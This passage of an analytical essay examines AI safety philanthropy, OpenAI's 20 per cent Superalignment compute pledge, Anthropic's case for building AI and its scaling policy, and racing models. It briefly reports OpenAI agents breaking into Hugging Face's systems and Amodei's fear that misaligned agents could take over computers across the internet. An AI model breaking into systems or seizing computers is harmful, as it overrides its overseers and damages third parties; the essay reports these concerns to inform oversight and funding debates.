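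Berger attributes the growth in 2025 more to tractability. He wrote that the field at first lacked both talent and a clear idea of what to do, but that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety experiments easier, and technical research mainly lacked money and people. Coefficient asked researchers for proposals and made more than 200 technical safety grants that year. Its *Request for Proposals* also cited timelines, telling applicants that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade.

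Spending rose partly because the donors became richer. Berger reported that Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and Coefficient has also spent more on global health and farm animal welfare, where beliefs about AI risk are not an obvious reason to spend more. Total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and may reach $2 billion in 2026, about three times the 2024 level. If AI safety had kept its share of the total, its budget would have grown from $168 million to about $500 million. It grew to twice that, so Coefficient also gave AI a larger share of its spending. This calculation is rough because the totals are inconsistent.

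The timing suggests that a simpler process for approving grants was another cause. In March 2026, Berger was already describing shorter timelines and eager donors, but he warned that giving on AI might not increase dramatically that year. That spring his colleagues simplified the process, and a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the main investigator. By late summer the budget was on course to almost triple. The greater willingness to spend came before the new process, which probably let staff act on it sooner. AI also advanced during those months, so beliefs about timing may have changed again.

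The growth can be explained from the published record without assuming a higher estimate of the risk, though staff may have raised their estimates privately. Berger told Ben Smith, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), that the original case rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

### Other funders

Coefficient provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, though its share is falling. The table gives rough estimates based on public information from mid-2026.

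| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
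| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |

On these figures, Coefficient's share falls from about 74 per cent to 56 per cent. The 2026 total is especially uncertain. The Longview estimate, for instance, is twice what Longview directed in the first half of the year.

The funders also define the field differently. The $400 million for Coefficient in 2025 is the total of its published grants under two broad programmes, while Coefficient's own figure of $351 million covers a narrower set of work. The OpenAI Foundation's money is for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic's $30 million, which also appears on the EA Forum, includes work on the welfare of AI systems. Some money is also counted twice. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its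 own grants.

Even with these errors, philanthropic spending has passed the $1 billion or so a year that Shulman and Thornley proposed for AI safety and governance. It is still far below the budgets in Jones's model, such as 1 per cent of US GDP, which would be about 160 times the 2026 total. Developers had far more money than safety researchers from the start. When Karnofsky wrote his essays, OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion to it, about a thousand times the annual budget of the Future of Humanity Institute.

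### Too few people to spend it

A funder with $1 billion still needs people to choose grants, researchers to do the work and organisations to employ them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in an online discussion that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this grantmaking for a year or two. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. The two shortages are connected because busy grantmakers have little time to help create new projects.

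*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls this second kind of work "active grantmaking". A grantmaker identifies a neglected problem, writes a plan for an organisation to work on it and looks for someone to lead the organisation. Berger has found that new organisations take much more staff time per dollar at first but can absorb more money later, so he thought the AI budget might not rise much in 2026.

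Coefficient says staff time is still the main limit on its work. About 70 of its employees work on AI safety, so a budget of $1 billion comes to roughly $14 million each. Larger grants and shorter investigations let each person distribute more. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first speaking with its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Speed is useful if powerful AI is close, but it leaves less time to discover that a plan is weak and makes the budget a less reliable sign of how much good research the money will produce.

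Higher pay also limits how many more people a larger budget can employ. Berger wrote that some of the people Coefficient wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. If an organisation that spends all its money on staff doubles its budget and raises pay by 50 per cent, it can employ only a third more people. The higher pay may still be worthwhile if it attracts better researchers, but if they leave another safety team to join, the field gains less than the organisation does.

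MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so a lack of interest does not fully explain the shortage. Some applicants may be unsuitable, and others may be turned away because there are too few places and experienced supervisors. More money could create places within months, but supervisors take years to train.

### Fortunes made in AI

Moskovitz and Tuna, who made their fortune from Facebook, moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims that the stake is now worth more than $7.7 billion and makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. If so, Anthropic's rising value has paid for far more safety work than any change of opinion at Coefficient could have alone. Because a nonprofit holds the shares, the gain should go to charity rather than the couple, but the charity's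 budget still depends on Anthropic's success.

Much more money of this kind may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy if both companies went public. Anthropic had done so by late November. Giving away a tenth of the $370 billion each year would come to $37 billion, only part of which would go to AI safety.

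Independent checking of AI companies already depends on donors. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient had given Redwood the $36m grant in November 2025. Berger told Smith that Redwood's work would not exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves.

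TNW argues that this makes scrutiny of AI companies depend on their share prices, so a crash would cut its funding just when it became more important. Scrutiny would become more important if investors fled after a serious accident, but if the crash came because AI had stopped improving, the danger would probably fall too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few people in the field how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One reported that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated 10 per cent, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Another suggested that a crash might do little harm to safety work, since funding would then matter less.

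Donors with shares also have a conflict of interest. Bass argues that METR cannot judge Anthropic independently because organisations that depend on Anthropic's rising value help fund it, and says that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". That overstates the connection, since a funder's investment does not make an evaluator the company's employee. Showing that the money had influenced METR's findings would require evidence such as milder reports on Anthropic's models than on similar ones from OpenAI. The incentive still exists, though, and it could also make evaluators too harsh on OpenAI, whose troubles may help Anthropic, its main rival.

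Coefficient is not the only funder with this problem. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Macroscopic also invested in Anthropic's first two rounds. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* accepts that three downgrades suggest SaferAI is not simply friendly, but objects that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Disclosure would let readers judge the conflict, but it would not give evaluators another source of income. Many safety organisations rely on several of the same donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), a research group's announcement, names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's principal supporters.

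Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a stake in the rivalry between AI companies than others do. He also said Coefficient shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation, so it has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether money manufactures concern

Other critics think the funding creates the fear it is meant to address. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of the technology. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors and identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. She concluded that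 the movement was "top down" rather than popular.

Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money". The two countries also differ in other ways, including their news media and recent economic growth, so the poll cannot show what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had created the public's distrust, more people would probably mention extinction. Weiss-Blatt's total also includes money for studying the risk, so it does not measure spending on publicity.

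Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential, that leaders across the political spectrum see unprecedented risks in it, and that its own grants support "thoughtful nonpartisan work". This reply defends the grants' purpose but does not address the charge that they influence opinion. Donors fund courses, fellowships and journalism partly because they hope to change what people think and do. Neither this aim nor the critics' own interests, such as venture capitalists' possible gains from lighter regulation, shows that either side's beliefs are wrong.

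Surveys of AI researchers give the charge limited support. While Open Philanthropy built up its programme, more researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority, but their median estimate of the danger did not rise. Donors may have contributed to this change in priorities by making the field larger and more respectable, but better AI models could have had the same effect.

In 2016, Karnofsky worried that paying people to think and talk about the misuse of AI would give them an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. He proposed funding analysts willing to argue against regulation where it was not justified. A funder can look for such people, but an organisation whose next grant depends on the danger being serious will still find it hard to report that the danger has shrunk.

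## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

Much of what an AI company spends on safety is computing power, which outsiders cannot see. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and admitted that they had no solution for controlling such a system. OpenAI therefore created the Superalignment team to solve the main technical problems within four years, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work, spread over the same period.

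Leike, the head of alignment, and Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder, gave no probability of extinction. Their research plan explains why they wanted computing power in particular better than the stakes do. They hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale, which would take a great many chips. They were also optimistic that a concentrated effort could succeed. The announcement was also a job advertisement for leading machine-learning researchers, so a large pledge helped OpenAI recruit.

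### A fifth of the 2023 stock

The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to what OpenAI had obtained by July 2023. OpenAI did not give that amount in the announcement or say whether it included chips on order. Many readers took the pledge to be larger than it was. The South China Morning Post presented it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and a year later five US senators asked about "20 percent of its computing resources".

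Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and its capacity doubled every year. The pledge would cover 20 units. If the company kept those 20 units reserved for alignment, they would make up 20 per cent of its capacity in the first year, 10 per cent in the second, 5 per cent in the third and 2.5 per cent in the fourth.

Even this may overstate the commitment. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source familiar with the team who said nobody had told its members how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and the bulk in the final year. The table applies these readings to the example and adds the popular reading.

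| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of total capacity, as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| A twentieth of the 2023 stock, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Nearly all in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

Under the most generous reading, alignment researchers get 15 times as much computing power as under the least generous. The gap widens if capacity grows faster. If capacity doubled every six months, 20 units would be 0.3 per cent of it by the fourth year.

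### The team runs short

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people and moved the members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities", as Fortune (2024) reported. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

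Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power. Its compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed each quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But one source said the shortage had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

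These sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. People whose requests failed may also judge the company harshly. But the sources agree on the main point, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge, what steps it was taking and, if it would not, what share of its computing power safety research received (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). It said it had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company, not for one team, but did not say how much that work had received. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the commitment on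 social media, NDTV reported.

The original wording partly supports this account. Leike and Sutskever wrote that they expected "many teams to contribute", so compute used elsewhere in the company could count. But they promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described this work as additional to making products such as ChatGPT safer. OpenAI widened the range of work that could count when it answered in terms of "AI safety". The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise under its least demanding interpretations. Doing so would take a much smaller share of its compute than in 2023, because its total compute has grown.

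Nothing suggests that OpenAI's leaders had stopped believing in the danger. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". People outside the alignment team were also concerned. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results from a project on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He and a colleague wondered how to alert people, but the company kept developing the models.

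Altman and Brockman also described a new approach to safety, in which OpenAI would test models in development more and theorise less about future ones. This could justify moving the chips, but they described it only after the team had gone, so it is weak evidence of why managers had refused the team's requests. Office politics probably made the shortage worse. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman regained his job, which left the team without its most influential advocate. Five of Kahn's sources said access to chips got worse after that, but another said the team had been short of them from the beginning. The most likely underlying cause is that OpenAI never made the pledge a fixed line in the quarterly budget, so alignment had to compete for scarce chips like any other project.

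OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought the change could have merit. Safety researchers who work beside the people training new models may find problems sooner, but without their own budget they may find it harder to protect their share of the chips.

### What OpenAI has paid for since

In 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a British government programme that funds independent research. OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe. It said its own staff were well placed to do research that needs the strongest models and a lot of compute, while outsiders could pursue theoretical ideas that do not fit a company's plans. If today's methods fail on stronger systems, the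 world will need approaches that do not share their weaknesses.

This is a reasonable argument about how to spend money effectively. OpenAI also left the choice of projects to the programme's existing process, which limits the company's influence over the results. But the sum is small, about a fifth of the programme's £27 million fund and about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving granted for technical safety research in 2025.

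The OpenAI Foundation intended to give away $1 billion in 2026, but AI resilience is only one of its three initial programmes, alongside work such as curing diseases.

In September 2026 the company itself announced a different $1 billion commitment. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, it will subsidise AI tools, training and technical help for people who defend essential services against cyberattacks. This may prevent serious harm, but it is not alignment research. Its cost to OpenAI also depends on how the company values access to its own products.

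OpenAI also uses a large amount of computing power to monitor its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the figure in August 2026, when the company had paused some of its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Both had emerged within the previous few weeks, so they are a more likely cause of the new monitoring overhead than the fear of extinction OpenAI had expressed three years earlier.

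### What a larger share might achieve

Gan models a company that moves compute from customers to safety research, and identifies the conditions needed for a larger safety share to reduce the risk substantially. In the model, a regulator can raise the share from an initial 5 per cent, but must limit both the services customers lose and the delay to stronger models.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at a monthly rate of

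0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

where s is the share of compute spent on safety. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The danger in any month is multiplied by exp(−S). At the starting share, it takes about eight months to accumulate enough knowledge to halve all later danger.

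Adding up the danger over the whole period of development gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

When customers pay for the extra safety work, Gan's fall from 75 to 51 per cent means that H falls from 1.39 to 0.71, and the fall from 25 to 14 per cent means that H falls from 0.29 to 0.15. The plan removes just under half of H in both cases.

Timing accounts for part of the gain. If safety research receives a constant 14.8 per cent of compute, the probability falls only to 57.7 per cent. The better plan starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and returns to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability. Spending early takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage. The knowledge gained also protects against all the later danger.

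By this logic, a pledge is poor if it delivers most of its compute in the last year. But this holds only if early research is useful. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, there is more reason to wait. In Gan's model, later safety work can be the better choice only if research becomes more than three times as productive over the 18 months of development.

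The most important assumption is how productive safety research is at the start. Gan chose the rate of learning so that an initial 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, a target taken from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured the actual rate. Gan also tested a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe with 5% on safety | With 14.5% on safety |
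|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Danger continues after development is complete | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

The starting probabilities differ because Gan kept the underlying danger the same, so less productive research gives less protection at the original 5 per cent share. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, nearly tripling its share lowers the probability by about one percentage point. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and that rivals do not react to the company's choices.

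Gan also finds that when capability research takes more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute, the company gives up less by taking extra compute for safety from that research than from customers. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If that is right, the chips Leike's team wanted should have come from work on stronger models rather than from ChatGPT's users. By 2025 the estimated share had fallen to about half, and at that level the better source depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use once development was complete.

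### What outsiders would need to check a pledge

OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the chips it had secured by July 2023. That share is not comparable with Anthropic's figure for safety work or OpenAI's own figure for monitoring, because each is a percentage of something different. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026. If research took half of all the company's compute, that would be 3 per cent of the total. OpenAI's monitoring figure is an overhead, measured against the compute a job needs without monitoring. With an overhead of 20 per cent, a job that needed 100 units now needs 120, so monitoring takes a sixth of the new total.

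A schedule matters because a company that promises a total over four years can put off delivering it until the people who made the promise have left. Sutskever and Leike left within ten months of the promise. OpenAI already reviewed its compute budget every quarter, so it could have published a quarterly target and the amount delivered.

Defining safety work is harder, since some research makes models both safer and more capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher and points out that such a system could also do alignment research. This resembles the 2023 Superalignment plan, but the same system would speed up work on stronger models. If OpenAI counted all the compute used to build it as safety spending, the company could claim a large increase without changing its plans. A stricter definition might count only projects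 that OpenAI would not pursue for commercial reasons, though an outsider would find that hard to judge.

Someone independent also has to see the records. The senators could only ask, and journalists had to rely on employees who were afraid to be named. Cloud providers can tell whether customers are training models or running them, according to research that Gan cites, but distinguishing safety research from capability research requires knowing what each project is for. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a related arrangement, in which the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began evaluating the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models in November 2026. Auditing a pledge would mean giving such a group access to records of chip use as well.

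A company could promise, for example, that at least 10 per cent of the chip-hours it uses each quarter will go to projects on a published list, and that an outside auditor will confirm the figure. If it broke that promise, the public could find out within months.

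## Anthropic: a belief in great danger as a reason to build

In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, partly out of fear of AI. They wanted to develop the most capable AI systems more carefully than they expected others to. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei recalled thinking that such a significant technology needed people who would "get it right". He said AI models are hard to control because developers grow them more than they build them.

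### The case for building

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founders started from the belief that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and they were not confident that it would go well. Amodei set out the rest of the argument in his second essay on pacing, in November 2026.

He believes that many companies and states can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal would not prevent it. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs. The risk of people losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it, and on whether the developer will withhold it if something looks wrong. A careful company can therefore make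 its own models safer.

Amodei thinks such a company can also make its competitors' models safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

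In September Amodei had added a political reason to build AI. If careful developers refuse, he wrote, people lose its benefits or the technology ends up "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Someone who accepts all this has more reason to build AI the more dangerous they think it is, because it would hardly matter who built AI first if it were harmless.

### What Amodei's 25 per cent means

On 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), the probability he gives to AI destroying humanity. He said that he hated the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). His answer could also cover outcomes that people survive, such as a lasting dictatorship, and he gave no time span.

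Two years earlier he had told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". The later figure is higher, but the wording differs and both answers were offhand, so they are weak evidence that he became more worried.

In November 2026 he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". This is compatible with 25 per cent if that figure is a forecast that allows for people making worse choices. On this reading, Anthropic hopes to remove the part of the risk that comes from those choices.

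### The argument in numbers

Suppose a careful company is racing one rival to build the first extremely powerful AI system. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful company wins and 20 per cent if the rival does. Each is equally likely to win, so the overall risk is 15 per cent. If the careful company drops out, the rival is certain to win and the risk rises to 20 per cent. Staying in the race therefore lowers the risk by five percentage points.

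The company's presence may also speed up the race, leaving both developers less time for safety work. If this raises each risk by a third, to 13.3 and 26.7 per cent, the average is 20 per cent and staying no longer has an advantage. The table shows other possibilities.

| What the careful company does | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | – | 20% | 20% |
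| Stays, with no effect on the rival | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Stays and speeds up the race | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20% |
| Stays, and the rival copies some of its safeguards | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Stays, with both effects | 13.3% | 18.7% | 16% |
| Stays, but is less careful than it thinks | 18% | 20% | 19% |

Staying lowers the overall risk if

m × (q × a + (1 − q) × b) < b

where a is the risk if the careful company wins, b is the risk if the rival wins, q is the careful company's chance of winning, and m is the factor by which its presence multiplies both risks. With a at 10 per cent, b at 20 and q at one half, m must be below 1.33. If the company has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it can raise both risks by up to two-thirds before its presence does harm. With a 20 per cent chance, it can raise them by only a ninth. Amodei acknowledges this tension: a leading company has more influence over others,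 but being ahead also accelerates the field.

The limit on m stays the same if both risks are a tenth as large. Two people with very different estimates of p(doom) can therefore agree on whether the company should stay, as long as they agree on how much safer it is than its rival and how much it speeds up the race. A higher p(doom) only increases the harm that a wrong decision would do.

Nobody has measured m, and Amodei's evidence for a good influence on rivals comes largely from his experience of recruiting. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the company had said nothing about its investors' and employees' incentives to speed up, or about how its actions would affect other developers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better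 safety. He considers this a bad exchange because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

Someone could think that founding Anthropic in 2021 was a mistake and still want the company to continue. Founding it added a competitor, but closing it now might slow the race very little, because many of its researchers would probably join other developers, which could also take over its chips and customers.

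Besides staying in the race or leaving it, a company might be able to help establish a common rule on pace. In Gan's model, such a rule cut the probability of catastrophe far more than extra safety spending did, so helping to establish one might do more good than winning.

### How racing lowers safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to work out how much safety competing teams would choose. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which avoids disaster with a probability equal to that team's s.

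A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues looked for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own level of safety. If n teams compete and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

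s = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses

s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × e)

again up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster when μ is 1, so that the greatest possible difference in capability matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own |
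|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk because a team loses more when a rival wins. More teams usually raise it too, because each has a smaller chance of winning. But at very low enmity, adding a third team can lower the risk slightly. With enmity (e) at 0.1 and each team knowing its own capability, the risk falls from 39.4 per cent with two teams to 37.5 per cent with three, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more care and still win.

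Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak drops precautions to keep up, and stronger teams respond by dropping some of theirs. If every team's capability is known to all and enmity is at its maximum, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. When μ is 1, a leader that is 0.05 ahead of the second team has a 95 per cent chance of causing disaster.

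The danger falls if skill matters more than corner-cutting. If μ is 4, the risk for teams at full enmity that each know only their own capability falls from 67 to 8 per cent with two teams, and from 83 to 33 per cent with five.

The model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these percentages are not forecasts. It also leaves out what Anthropic hopes to contribute. All teams have the same preferences, none can make another's precautions easier by publishing research, and no government can require a minimum level of precaution. In this model, a new entrant usually makes a disaster more likely.

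The model does help to separate two reasons a company may want to beat its rivals: it expects them to be careless, or it would dislike their success even if their AI were safe. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first rests partly on the second reason, which counts as enmity. Enmity may be justified, but the stronger it is, the more risk a company will accept to win.

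### A promise to pause

Because Anthropic builds technology it considers dangerous, it needs a way to show that it would stop if necessary. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which borrowed its system of levels from the containment rules for dangerous microbes. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities.

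To find out when that happened, it would test a model during training each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to allow for improvements made after the main training. Like the trigger Neustadt and Fineberg wanted for swine flu, the rule did not require people to agree on a probability. But Anthropic wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and could amend the policy.

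The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with Level 3 safeguards, including filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the weights. Preparing these in advance took money and staff time, but the company did not have to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's. This fits Amodei's account of a race to the top, though governments were also pressing all three companies to act.

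A revision in October 2024 had already weakened the promise. It allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026 the company entirely dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires regular public reports on risk and still allows for a delay if Anthropic is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that organisers of a campaign against Anthropic cited the dropped commitments in November 2026.

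Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. In the example above, a pause long enough for the rival to win carries the same 20 per cent risk as leaving. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show whether a model was dangerous or safe, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

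Critics can reply that competition was the reason for making the promise. Rivals were racing in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters most when a company has much to lose by stopping. Companies that copy Anthropic's good practices could also copy its retreat. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm.

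The revision came five months after Amodei gave his figure of 25 per cent, so a high estimate of the danger did not preserve the commitment. If anything, the belief that careless rivals were dangerous gave the company a reason to drop it. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would persuade the company of this, and outsiders cannot check a condition that depends on what the company believes.

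### A call for limits

On 8 September 2026, the day he resigned, Jacob Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards AI that could improve itself. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Within days, Amodei called for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours.

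Amodei's own reasons for the essay concerned events at AI companies that summer, though Coxon's resignation may have hastened it. Models had begun to help build their successors, and he feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to control the models. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over computers across the whole internet.

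His November essay proposed a US law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Finally, the government could block the training or release of models whose safeguards were too weak for their capabilities.

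The waiting period is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps design the next. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Even if the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, he expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the idea but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and, because the United States is not that far ahead of China, probably an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

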